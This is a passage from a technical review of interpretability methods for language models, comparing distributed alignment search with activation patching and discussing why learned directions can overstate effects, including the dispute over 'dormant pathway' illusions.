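| θ | Largest effect of one direction, relative to patching |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 45° | 1.21 |
| 60° | 1.50 |
| 79.7° | 3.30 |
| 85° | 6.24 |

The ratio grows with the angle mainly because patching becomes less effective. The effect of patching is |**w**||**Δ**| cos θ, where |**w**| and |**Δ**| are the lengths of the two vectors, and it falls to zero at a right angle. The effect of the halfway direction is ½|**w**||**Δ**|(1 + cos θ), which is at least half of |**w**||**Δ**| at angles up to 90°.

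Across 798 combinations of a two-answer task and a model, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° between the average change **Δ** and the readout direction. The middle half of the angles fell between 73.1° and 83.2°, which corresponds to ratios of roughly 2.2 to 4.7. At the median angle, **Δ** moves the activation along the readout direction by only 18% of the length of **Δ**, because most of the change is irrelevant to the choice between the two answers. Copying along the halfway direction raises this to 59%. That edit is only 77% as long as **Δ**, so checking for unusually large edits would not reveal the problem.

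The angle from the training pairs predicts the largest effect on the test pairs with a median error of 2.1–5.6%, depending on the model. The direction DAS learns is also close to the predicted one, with a median cosine of 0.89–0.98 between them.

The formula also explains why simple methods do not have a larger effect than patching. A direction exactly along the average change has the same effect as patching, and so does the readout direction, while every direction strictly between them has a larger effect. Difference-in-means finds a direction close to the average change, and it scored almost the same as patching after CausalGym's code was corrected.

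In larger models, the effect of a learned direction can exceed that of the whole activation by more. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the smallest and largest of three model sizes in each family. Measured as a multiple of T, the largest possible effect on a typical task was 24% higher in the largest model than in the smallest for Pythia, 30% higher for Qwen2.5 and 41% higher for Llama. The effect of DAS rose by 16%, 18% and 29%, respectively. There was almost no growth on factual tasks in Qwen2.5 and Llama. The angle can't show where a model computes a variable, because every effect on the output passes through the readout.

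### How the loss chooses the direction

The range limits where a trained direction can end up, but doesn't determine where it will. To find out, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained rank-one DAS at the readout of fourteen models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on up to 90 tasks. They trained with each loss from the same three random directions and on the same sentences, so only the loss differed.

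The usual cross-entropy loss rewards more certainty than the model has. In the invented example from the first section, the source run has log odds of 4. If the full stop and "her" were the only possible tokens, an intervention that reproduced this output exactly would have a loss of 0.018. An intervention that raised the log odds to 8 would have a loss of 0.0003, so training moves towards the larger effect.

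A squared error with target T removes this incentive. For each pair, it squares the difference between the intervention's effect and that pair's total effect, so overshooting increases the error as much as falling short by the same amount.

CDAS, a variant of DAS that Bao and colleagues proposed in 2026, instead trains the intervention to match the source run's probabilities for all possible next words. Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The loss is zero when the distributions are identical, so training does not reward making the model more certain than it was in the source run.

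| Loss | Lowest when | Median effect at the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | the source answer is certain | 1.64–3.00 T, depending on the model |
| Squared error aimed at T | the effect on each pair equals its total effect | 3.0% away from T |
| CDAS | all next-word probabilities match the source run | 0.91–1.06 T, depending on the model |

This is strong evidence that the loss causes most of the excess. More training doesn't remove the difference between the two losses. After ten passes through the data instead of one, the effect is slightly closer to the largest possible effect with cross-entropy and slightly closer to T with squared error.

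The excess also remains on new test pairs that resemble the training pairs. When the task is to choose between two names, the effect of cross-entropy DAS exceeds T on unseen templates in all 13 cases. On Kumon and Yanaka's out-of-distribution sentences, its median effect drops to 0.45 T, but in more than half of those cases even the best direction from the training pairs has no significant effect above T.

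CDAS is most useful at the readout when one direction can reproduce the source run. It takes its target from that run, so a researcher doesn't have to specify the answer words for the loss. It is less dependable than its medians suggest, because its effect ranges from −0.15 T to 1.95 T across tasks and models. Differences in the probabilities of unrelated words can move the learned direction away from the one that gives T. The squared error is more consistent, and its effect is within 7.2% of T in three quarters of cases, but it can also miss T if no single direction works for all the pairs.

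A benchmark that counts flipped answers would rank directions trained with cross-entropy first, although their effect is the furthest from what the model does. Their median accuracy per model is 0.96–1.00, compared with 0.93–0.97 for patching and 0.86–0.94 for directions trained with squared error.

The best direction exceeds T in 1,124 cases, and the direction trained with cross-entropy also does in all but 28 of them. In 27 of those 28, the base answer is "ever", as in Kumon and Yanaka's sentences with negative polarity items. The models give "ever" a median probability of 0.003–0.006. The largest effects come mostly from making "ever" less likely still, which raises the log odds but barely changes the cross-entropy loss, so training does little to favor those directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz added the reverse of every pair, DAS gained as much from making the base answer less likely as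 the best direction did.

### The right target inside the network

At the readout, T is the right target because patching gives exactly T. At most other sites patching gives less than T, so a loss aimed at T trains the direction to have a larger effect than the site contributes. The table shows linear fits over the sites in the six small models from the previous section, and what each fit implies where patching has a small or a full effect.

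| Method | Fitted effect (p = patching effect) | If patching gives 0.1 T | If patching gives T |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, cross-entropy | 0.22 T + 1.46p | 0.37 T | 1.68 T |
| DAS, squared error aimed at T | 0.21 T + 0.80p | 0.29 T | 1.01 T |
| DAS, squared error aimed at the site's patching effect | 0.91p | 0.09 T | 0.91 T |
| Difference-in-means | 0.88p | 0.09 T | 0.88 T |

Training the direction toward T prevents overshooting only at sites that carry nearly the whole effect. At weak sites, it inflates the result almost as much as training with cross-entropy does. Training the direction to match the effect of patching the whole activation at the same site removes most of the excess at both weak and strong sites.

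CDAS doesn't solve this problem, because its target is the output of the source run rather than the output after patching the site. Among the 4,630 sites where patching has no significant positive effect, Tanyel and Ayvaz classify 3,720 as off-route with CDAS, 4,300 with cross-entropy and 4,354 with the squared error aimed at T. The median effect at these sites is smaller with CDAS, though, at 0.02 T against 0.04 T for that squared error. These two losses had only one training run per site, so small differences between them mean little.

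A direction can also have a larger effect than the whole activation without any training. For the tasks without names, Tanyel and Ayvaz calculated the average change of the activation and the average gradient at each site. Summed over the sites, interventions along these two directions have 0.88 and 0.93 times the effect of patching, while interventions along the direction halfway between them have 2.11 times the effect of patching. The size of the effect depends on which direction a researcher copies, and cross-entropy training tends to find directions like the halfway one.

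When DAS is trained to match the patching effect, the two methods agree by construction, so the resulting map is not independent evidence about which sites matter. The procedure is more useful for finding a direction with a realistically sized effect at a site that patching has already identified.

### How a learned direction changes attention

Most sites are at earlier words, and information there can reach the last token only through attention. A head at the last token computes a score for each position, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The activation at a site therefore both supplies the content that the head copies and affects the score, which determines how much of that content the head copies.

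The score follows the same arithmetic as the log odds. If **g** is the gradient of the score at the site, patching changes the score by **g**·**Δ**, and an intervention along **a** changes it by (**g**·**a**)(**a**·**Δ**). The largest change that one direction can cause is

½(**g**·**Δ** + |**g**||**Δ**|)

Suppose the head's score doesn't depend on anything that differs between the two sentences. Then **g**·**Δ** is zero, and patching the whole activation does not change the score to first order. Patching only along the direction halfway between **g** and **Δ** can still raise the score by ½|**g**||**Δ**|.

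Suppose, with invented numbers, that the position has an attention weight of 0.01 and |**g**||**Δ**| is 12. Patching leaves the weight at 0.01. The halfway direction adds 6 to the score, which multiplies the odds of this position by about 400, from 1 to 99 to roughly 4 to 1. The weight rises to 0.80, so most of what this head copies to the last token now comes from a word that contributed almost nothing before.

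In real models, freezing attention removes 58% of the amount by which the effect of DAS exceeds that of patching, summed over all 18,221 sites. The effect of patching itself hardly depends on changes in attention, since 90% of it remains when attention is frozen. Freezing only the last token's attention removes 43% of the excess, so most of the attention-dependent part comes from what the last token attends to.

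For example, DAS produces an effect of 0.86 T at the verb in the film review at layer 10, and Tanyel and Ayvaz traced part of this effect to a head in layer 12. When the source review is negative, patching the learned direction increases the last word's attention to the verb. When the source is positive, patching the same direction reduces this attention, and the effect is only 0.03 T. The difference is probably because swapping the base and source reverses the change along the direction, and an attention weight that is already small can't fall much further.

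Freezing attention removes none of the excess at the last token, because the model reads the answer directly from that position. The 2.98 T at the readout comes entirely from the geometry of the halfway direction.

Freezing attention removes a median of 57–72% of the DAS effect on negative polarity and filler-gap tasks, depending on the model, but only 16–26% on agreement tasks. DAS results for filler-gap sentences are therefore especially likely to include changes in attention that patching does not produce.

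The formula for the score shows that this mechanism is possible but is a poor predictor of where it will occur. The formula covers only the first layer that reads the patched site, and attention often rises most in a later layer. In the film review, no head in that first layer raises its attention to the verb by more than 0.02. Simple measures, such as the size of **Δ**, predict the role of attention at a site as well as the formula does.

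### Larger subspaces and tasks with many answers

With two possible answers, copying more dimensions hardly helps, because any extra direction perpendicular to both the best direction and the readout direction adds nothing to the effect. The largest possible effect is therefore the same for every size of subspace up to one dimension short of the whole activation. Only copying the whole activation is guaranteed to give the patching effect.

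At the readout, in the thirteen models that don't limit their logits, DAS with 64 dimensions has 0.97–1.00 times the effect of DAS with one. Tanyel and Ayvaz also trained an intervention that copies everything except a single learned direction. Its effect still exceeded T in 1,129 of 1,149 cases, because training can leave out a direction that counteracts the change in the output.

The sentiment study by Tigges and colleagues has a similar pattern. Their loss is the logit difference, which rewards a larger effect without limit. In Pythia-1.4b, their DAS subspaces with one, two and three dimensions scored 109.8%, 110.4% and 110.2%. This is weak support because they trained at one word and measured at every word. The larger subspaces transferred less well to real film reviews, where the score fell from 47.0% with one dimension to 42.8% with two and 35.9% with three.

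When a task has many different answers, the gradients no longer share one direction, and a single learned direction can have a smaller effect than patching the whole activation. Suppose that one pair has **w** = **Δ** = (1, 0) and another has **w** = **Δ** = (0, 1). Patching has an effect of 1 on each. A direction along the first axis has an effect of 1 on the first pair and 0 on the second, which averages ½, and every other direction has the same average. A single direction therefore can't match the patching effect, whatever loss is used to train it, but a two-dimensional subspace can.

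The real counterpart is the task with twenty names, which has 43 or 44 different pairs of answers. On this task, the effect of a single direction was far below T, but with 16 dimensions DAS reaches 1.13–1.60 T. A rank-one experiment on such a task would suggest that DAS doesn't tend to overshoot. On other tasks with several answers, the effect of DAS stays almost the same as the subspace gets larger. Their predicted maximum also grows with the size of the subspace, but the growth doesn't carry over from the training pairs to the test pairs.

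Restricting the directions training can search could be more effective than changing how much it copies. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculated the effect of restricting **a** to an eight-dimensional subspace of a 2,048-dimensional activation, spanned by the direction of the average change and seven random directions. At an angle of 80°, the largest effect drops from 3.38 to about 1.03 times the patching effect, because such a small subspace contains very little of the readout direction. This first-order calculation has not yet been tested experimentally.

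### Where the first-order account fails

This argument treats the network as linear over the distance **Δ**, an approximation whose accuracy varies. Attribution patching already used **w**·**Δ** to estimate the effect of activation patching, with the gradient taken from the base run. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two situations in which this estimate misses important components. In the first, an attention weight is saturated, meaning so close to 0 or 1 that its gradient is almost zero, although the actual patch would change the weight considerably. In the second, a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers, so a small error in either can make the estimate far too small.

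Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the size of the error. The leading term that the estimate omits is

½ **Δ**·(H**Δ**)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. They added this term once for the full distance, or split the distance into five steps and recalculated the gradient at each. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

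| Model and task | **w**·**Δ** alone | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |

In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshoots and makes the estimate worse. On the factual task, even five steps leave most of the error. The second input in that task comes from inserting a random token, so the activations may change more than they would between two carefully matched sentences.

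Tanyel and Ayvaz reduce the error by taking the gradient at the midpoint between the base and source activations. For example, if z were x² and x went from 0 to 1, the gradient at the start would be 0, which predicts no change, but the gradient at the midpoint would be 1, which predicts the change exactly. With the midpoint gradient, the trace of M is within a few percent of T at the readout and typically 1–3% above the measured patching effect inside the network.

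The midpoint doesn't remove the second-order error for a single direction, because changing one direction moves the activation to a different place than patching does. At 4,894 of the 18,221 sites inside the network, at least one of the three DAS runs has a larger effect than the predicted maximum. Attention accounts for most of this, as freezing it removes 0.85 of the DAS effect there. Across sites, the predicted excess has a mean rank correlation of 0.62 with the measured excess. The prediction is useful on CausalGym's tasks (0.79) but poor on RAVEL's factual tasks (0.32).

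At the readout, the main exception is Gemma-2-9B, which passes its final logits through a function that flattens towards ±30, so equal changes in the activation don't produce equal changes in the log odds. The largest measured effect exceeds the predicted maximum in 47 of 71 tasks, and in none without this function.

These failures affect the explanation and its predictions, but not the finding that DAS often has a larger effect than patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured both effects by running the model rather than estimating them from the gradient.

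## Why supervised methods can overstate late layers

A learned direction usually has a larger effect than the whole activation. This happens throughout the network, so it doesn't by itself make late layers look more important than early ones. Someone who says DAS overstates late layers could mean any of three distortions. The table illustrates them with invented log odds, with one column for patching and one for a DAS map with each distortion.

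| Site | Patching | DAS, middle layers too low | DAS, late layers too high | DAS, earlier word still active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output at the last token, middle layer | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Attention output at the last token, late layer | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Residual stream at "who", late layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A late layer's score can be too high. It can also be correct but look important because the middle layers' scores are too low, so no score around it is higher. In the last column, the scores for both attention outputs are correct, but the model seems to depend on the vector at "who" long after it has moved the information to the last token.

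Published results show all three problems. Kumon and Yanaka found low DAS scores on attention outputs, especially in the early and middle layers, and slightly inflated scores on late heads. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a much larger inflation at the readout. The negation map of Pythia-1b shows the third problem: DAS has a strong effect at "No" in layers where patching that word changes almost nothing.

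### Does the excess grow with depth?

If DAS inflated late layers in general, a site's depth would be a good predictor of its excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz ranked the sites of each map by excess and compared this ranking with rankings by seven simple quantities, including layer number. The best of the seven, the average size of the patching effect on individual pairs, had a mean rank correlation of 0.45, so layer number did no better than that. The largest excess predicted from the gradients reached 0.62. On RAVEL's factual tasks, however, layer number ranks the sites better than the gradients do, so the excess probably does grow with depth there.

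The film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B shows why depth is a poor guide.

| Site | DAS effect divided by patching effect |
|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.62 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.97 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 8.5 |
| Last word, readout | 2.98 |

The largest ratio is in the middle of the network, at a word that by then contributes very little. But someone who looked only at the adjective and the last word would see DAS's estimates go from too low in an early layer to far too high at the end. These results come from one template in one model, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

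Absolute differences can also make a map look steeper. In the linear fit across all sites, DAS exceeds patching by 0.22 T where patching has no effect and by 0.68 T where it has the full effect. At the last token, patching the residual stream reaches the full effect in the late layers because the stream accumulates what earlier layers have added, so DAS exaggerates a rise that is already misleading. But the fit doesn't predict a bias against early layers, because patching the word that differs between the two sentences has close to the full effect in those layers.

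Arora and colleagues found that DAS and linear probes agree on the most important regions in each layer. This supports the path that DAS traces through the sentence, but it is little evidence of the relative importance of layers, because two methods can pick the same word in every layer and still disagree about which layer has the largest effect.

### Directions that write the answer

One explanation for inflated late-layer scores is that DAS trains on the answer token, so it favours directions that push the output towards that token. Such directions should be easiest to find near the readout, where a change to the activation vector that favours a full stop over "her" in one sentence does the same in nearly all others. In an early layer, the same change can have different effects in different sentences because the rest of the network still has to process the vector.

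On tasks with two possible answers, the gradients of different pairs are almost parallel at the readout. After Tanyel and Ayvaz aligned the gradients' signs, the average gradient was at least 99.96% as long as a typical one in every model without a cap on its logits.

A shared direction should take few examples to learn, and the training runs at the readout support this. After one pass through the data, usually 100 updates, runs from three random starting points had reached nearly the same direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.979. After ten passes, the median was 0.995.

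This also limits what we can detect with held-out pairs. Suppose a direction raises the log odds by 5 in every sentence of a certain type, and by another 2 for the particular nouns in the training set. New nouns remove the extra 2 but leave the 5, whether or not patching would produce an effect that large. On a version of Kumon and Yanaka's data with no sentences shared between training and test, DAS still exceeded T at the readout in 172 of the 196 cases where Tanyel and Ayvaz had found that a single direction could exceed it.

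All of these measurements come from the readout, so extending the explanation to late heads and attention outputs is an inference. It has some support from Alpaca, where the subspace that Wu and colleagues trained on "yes" and "no" transferred less well to "True" and "False" in the top few layers. A more direct test would be to measure how well the gradients agree at every layer and whether the excess on late heads follows that agreement.

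The explanation is incomplete, because Kumon and Yanaka found that DAS fails to generalise to sentences with new words and a new template. If the intervention only needed a direction that changes the answer, it should still work on those sentences. But it also needs the base and source activations to differ along that direction. In new sentences they may differ mainly along other directions, so the intervention would have little effect.

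### Why middle layers may score too low

A direction that overshoots would make scores too high, so it doesn't explain the low scores in the middle layers. Those scores may be low because a single direction is too narrow for a task with many answer words. This happens at the readout when the model has to choose among twenty names.

Tanyel and Ayvaz's readout measurements are evidence against narrowness as an explanation for Kumon and Yanaka's result, even though Kumon and Yanaka use several answer words for each construction. On these constructions and on agreement tasks with several verbs, going from one dimension to 16 changed the typical DAS effect by at most 0.02 T in any model. Several answer words therefore don't make one direction too narrow at the readout, at least when DAS trains on the same construction.

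The variety of input words may matter more inside the network. The activation at "sweet" in layer 2 probably still depends heavily on which adjective it is, and a single direction can't capture every difference between a positive adjective and a negative one. If the model has converted these differences into a more general signal by layer 8, that would explain why DAS nearly matches patching there. The same could be true of fillers such as "who" and "the man". This explanation is speculative because Tanyel and Ayvaz trained only single directions inside the network. Repeating the attention-output experiment with 2, 4 and 16 dimensions would test it.

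Another possibility is that training stops too early. This is less likely because the trends Kumon and Yanaka found with 100 updates largely held with 50 and 200. But even 200 updates may have been too few for the amount of data. With one construction left out, the other six have 400 pairs each after swapping. If they pooled all 2,400 pairs, 100 updates on batches of four would cover a sixth of them and 200 updates a third.

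At the readout, more training makes little difference. After one training pass, DAS reached 76–97% of the largest effect that Tanyel and Ayvaz could find for a single direction, depending on the model, and after ten passes it reached 81–98%. When they searched for the best solution to the DAS loss from an unrelated starting point, the direction they found typically had only 0.3–2.2% more effect than the trained one.

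The one exception was a sentiment task in Pythia-160m, where the three runs had effects of 1.47 T, 1.38 T and 0.15 T after one pass, and their average rose to 2.10 T after ten. With a single run per site, as in Kumon and Yanaka's study, an unlucky start like the third run's would make the site look unimportant. Tanyel and Ayvaz made only one pass inside the network, so they did not test whether directions in early layers need more passes.

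### Attention drawn back to an earlier word

The third distortion has the best-established cause. A learned direction can draw the last token's attention back to an earlier word. This can happen in any layer that a later attention head can read from. No attention heads remain after the last layer, so the effect must disappear there.

In the negation map, freezing attention removes nearly all of the late DAS effect at "No". Tanyel and Ayvaz found a similar result at the off-route sites of all their maps. Freezing every later attention weight removes 75% of the summed DAS effect there, and freezing only the weights of the last token removes 61%. Most of the DAS effect at these sites therefore depends on a change in what the last token attends to. That change doesn't explain inflated scores at the last token, where freezing attention leaves the excess unchanged.

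The same problem could affect a published account of how Pythia-1b learns negation. Arora and colleagues ran DAS on training checkpoints. At step 1,000, they found an effect at the word that differs between the prompts ("No" or "The") in every layer but the last, and another at the main verb. They also found an effect at "has" by step 2,000 and at "that" by step 3,000. They concluded that the model first learns to move the negation directly to the verb and later learns to move it through the intermediate words.

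The later stops are credible because patching confirms them in the fully trained model. The direct route is less certain, because DAS would also produce a strong row at "No" that ends just before the last layer if it drew attention back to that word. Tanyel and Ayvaz used patching to rebuild the map only for the final model, so a patching map of the step-1,000 checkpoint would be a useful check.

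### Opposite results on the same constructions

Kumon and Yanaka found that DAS scored lower than patching on attention outputs, while Tanyel and Ayvaz found that it scored higher at nearly all residual-stream sites on grammatical tasks that included the same constructions. Both studies include Pythia-1b, and their metrics give the same average on filler-gap pairs, so neither the model nor the metric explains the disagreement, but the studies also differ in several other ways.

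| | Kumon and Yanaka | Tanyel and Ayvaz |
|---|---|---|
| Sites for DAS | residual stream, attention and MLP outputs, single heads | residual stream |
| Training pairs | the other constructions | the tested construction |
| Test pairs for the main comparison | the left-out construction, with familiar or new vocabulary | new pairs of the same construction |
| Answer words | several per construction, varying between constructions | several on these constructions, one pair on most other tasks |
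| Training runs per direction | one | three |

The results conflict less than they appear to, because the shortfall concerns attention outputs, which Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test. But the type of site probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Suppose layer 3 is the first to bring any difference between the two sentences to the last token. Until then, the last token's residual stream is identical in both runs, so the attention output of layer 3 contains the entire difference. Copying that output therefore has the same result as copying the residual stream just after the model adds it, even when only a single direction is copied. At such a site, switching between the two components can't turn an excess into a shortfall. In later layers it could, because the residual stream also contains differences from earlier layers.

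Unfamiliar test sentences alone can reduce the effect of DAS from well above that of patching to well below it. At the readout, directions that Tanyel and Ayvaz trained on Kumon and Yanaka's constructions had a median effect of 1.61 T on ordinary test pairs, but only 0.45 T on pairs with new words and a new template. The site, loss and training pairs were the same. In a similar test, directions trained on the film-review template had a median effect of 0.83 T on other sentiment templates.

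This may not fully explain the attention outputs, where the shortfall appears even with familiar vocabulary. A direction trained on several other constructions may be a compromise that fits none of them well.

No study has yet varied the component, the training set, the test set and the number of answer words one at a time. The simplest next experiment would be to train DAS on the attention outputs using only "know" sentences and test it on new "know" sentences. If its scores rose above the patching scores, training on other constructions would be the likely cause of DAS's shortfall. If they stayed below, one direction would probably be too narrow for those sites.

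The closer agreement on single heads may arise because DAS has fewer dimensions to search. An activation in Pythia-1b has 2,048 entries, but each of a layer's eight heads works with only 256. If DAS searches only within a head's 256 dimensions, it is less able to find a direction that combines the input difference with an unrelated way of changing the answer. Under Tanyel and Ayvaz's formula for restricted directions, using 256 dimensions would lower the largest possible effect at an angle of 80° from 3.38 to about 1.6 times the patching effect. This estimate is rough because it treats the head's dimensions as random apart from the direction of the input difference, and the real angle at these heads is unknown.

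### Layer by layer on other tasks

In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) also compared DAS with patching the full vector at every layer. One task uses multiple-choice questions, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four options labelled by letters. They looked for two variables, the position of the correct option and the letter the model gives as its answer. For each layer, they kept the better of two token positions, the letter of the correct option and the last token.

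The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in percent, averaged over all layers and at the best layer.

| Variable and model | DAS, average | DAS, best layer | Patching, average | Patching, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, Gemma-2 2B | 95 | 97 | 61 | 100 |
| Answer letter, Llama-3.1 8B | 94 | 100 | 77 | 100 |
| Answer letter, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 86 | 95 | 35 | 99 |
| Position, Gemma-2 2B | 77 | 93 | 44 | 77 |

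For the answer letter, patching is certain to succeed at the last token after the last layer, but its average is much lower. The DAS average is close to its maximum, and Mueller and colleagues report that DAS isolates the letter at nearly every layer. DAS makes the early and middle layers look more important here than patching does, whereas Kumon and Yanaka found the opposite on attention outputs.

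This is consistent with the idea that a single direction is sometimes too narrow, because the subspaces in this experiment are much larger, with 16 dimensions for the position and half of the residual stream for the letter. But the training and test questions also come from the same task, so subspace size may not be the reason. Low patching accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean a small effect here, because in some pairs both the position and the letter change, and copying the whole vector can transfer the wrong one. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether DAS pushes the answer further than the model would.

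Mueller and colleagues found a misleading map that probably resulted from the choice of pairs rather than from training. They looked for the carry digit in two-digit addition in Llama-3.1 8B. With pairs that differed only in whether there was a carry, both DAS and patching pointed to the last token in the middle layers. But in those pairs the carry also determines the tens digit of the answer, and Mueller and colleagues think both methods had found that digit instead. With randomly chosen pairs, the apparent carry variable disappeared. Patching, like DAS, can therefore confuse an intermediate variable with the answer.

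A supervised search does not always favour late layers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* used Boundless DAS to search layers 7, 15, 23 and 31 for a carry digit, and the best candidate was in layer 7 for both versions of the model. This is weak evidence, because swapping the selected subspaces produced the predicted answer on at most one in eight problems.

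## The dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers disagreed about what learned directions show well before anyone had measured their excess across many tasks. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that copying a direction can change a model's answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. They called this an interpretability illusion. The developers of DAS replied in 2024 that it is not an illusion.

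The argument uses two kinds of direction. A direction is causally disconnected if moving the activation along it can't change the output. It is dormant if moving the activation along it would change the output, but ordinary inputs never do so. Copying the activation from one run into another along either kind alone doesn't change the output. Copying along a direction halfway between them can, because the two runs differ along the disconnected direction, and the copy converts part of that difference into movement along the dormant one. This is a special case of the general formula for a learned direction's effect.

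### A network with three hidden neurons

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that takes in a number x and returns it unchanged:

hidden activation = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first neuron is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output. The table shows what happens with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5.

| What is copied | Hidden activation | Output |
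|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The whole activation | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between the first and second neurons | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the network gives the source answer even though the third neuron still has its base value. The change comes from the second neuron, which is 0 for every possible input. This works for any pair of numbers, so interchange intervention accuracy would be 100%, and a test on new pairs would not show anything unusual.

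Makelov and colleagues point out a weakness in their own example. The same hidden layer can be described with rotated axes, one of which is the halfway direction. The activation is then (0.71x, −1.22x, 0), and the output is 1.41 times the first coordinate plus 1.73 times the third. Here the halfway direction carries x, while the original third neuron is a mixture of a disconnected axis and a dormant one. The network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either description. They reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the neurons of an MLP with the residual stream, and there is good evidence that different components do different kinds of work.

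### An MLP layer outside the circuit

The first real example is GPT-2 small's task of choosing the right name to complete sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". Four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name mover heads in layers 9 to 11 by signaling whether the repeated name came first or second. The layer 8 MLP sits between these two groups of heads, but earlier research had found that it made no significant contribution to the task.

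Makelov and colleagues paired each sentence with a version that swaps the first two names ("John and Mary went to the store"). The answer is "Mary" in both, so switching the whole input should change very little, and the total effect T can't be used as a reference for the size of a patch's effect. But a patch that copies only the position signal should make the name movers attend to the wrong name and the model answer "John". They therefore measured how much of the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" the patch removes. At 100% the model has no preference, and at 200% the preference is fully reversed.

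Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction in the MLP's hidden layer and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They tested both on sentences with new names, objects and places and a new template. An output matrix converts the hidden layer's 3,072 neurons into the 768 entries of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output (the matrix's null space). Any direction in the hidden layer therefore splits into a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't. The residual stream has no such matrix, so they split the direction there into a part that can affect where the three main name movers attend and a part that can't.

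| What is copied | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: all hidden neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: only the part that is read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: only the part that is ignored | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: only the part that is read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
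| Residual stream: only the part that is ignored | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Copying all the hidden neurons slightly increases the model's preference for the right name, while copying a single direction removes nearly half of that preference. The ignored part of that direction has no effect by itself, but removing it reduces the direction's effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. This roughly matches the prediction from the toy network, although the remaining part isn't completely dormant.

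The evidence for the direction in the residual stream is much stronger. It keeps most of its effect without the ignored part, and it is similar to the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive (a cosine of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions). Only the heads that signal the position write differently along it depending on which name comes first. Its effect is still larger than that of the whole residual stream, so a larger effect alone does not make a direction an illusion in Makelov and colleagues' sense.

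Two further experiments support their reading of the MLP result. In the first, they trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the change it produced to the real MLP's output. The effect was larger than in the real MLP, so the direction can't depend on anything the real MLP has learned. In the second, they trained a subspace with 100 dimensions, and copying it removed 62% of the logit difference. They then split each of its directions into the part that is ignored and the part that is read, and copied all 200 directions. This copies more of the activation, but the effect fell to 17% because the ignored parts no longer push the activation along the parts that are read.

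They expect such directions in almost any MLP between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it. The MLP's output matrix can write in every direction of the residual stream, including the one that carries the signal, so a dormant direction should exist. The MLP also receives the signal as part of its input, so its hidden neurons differ between the two runs even if the model never uses that difference.

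Two real signals in the MLP that cancel each other out could also explain the table. Makelov and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out for any single layer, but they consider it unlikely as a general explanation because the signals would have to cancel almost exactly in layer after layer. The random MLP is better evidence, since training can't have given it such a pair of signals.

### Facts and fact editing

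Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the effect for facts in GPT-2 XL. They took 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and trained a separate direction for each pair in the hidden neurons of an MLP. Copying activations along this direction often made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Copying all the hidden neurons, or only the part of the direction that affects the MLP's output, had a negligible effect. In the 2024 conference version, they report that the difference between the two subjects' activations has a cosine of about 0.9 with the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output and only about 0.4 with the part that does.

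The result also bears on fact editing. A method called ROME changes a stored fact by adding a matrix of rank one, **pq**ᵀ, to an MLP's output matrix W. If **b** and **s** are the hidden activations in the base and source runs, copying along a direction **a** changes the MLP's output by

((**s** − **b**)·**a**) W**a**

An edit makes exactly the same change at that token if **p** equals this vector and **q**·**b** = 1, so every successful patch of this kind has a matching edit. The edit also acts on all other tokens, but in their tests this made a negligible difference to the result. Conversely, a closely related intervention on one direction reproduced ROME's own edits well in layers 20 to 35, and it lost almost all its effect without the ignored part.

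Dormant pathways could explain why ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. An edit is meant to change the model, so it can legitimately use a dormant pathway, but its success doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Earlier layers determine the directions in which an activation varies across inputs, and nothing keeps these directions from overlapping with those that the next matrix maps to zero. A direction that represents a variable well will therefore usually have a component that the matrix maps to zero, and removing that component may weaken a patch. In their view, the test detects an ordinary fact about distributed representations and can reject good explanations.

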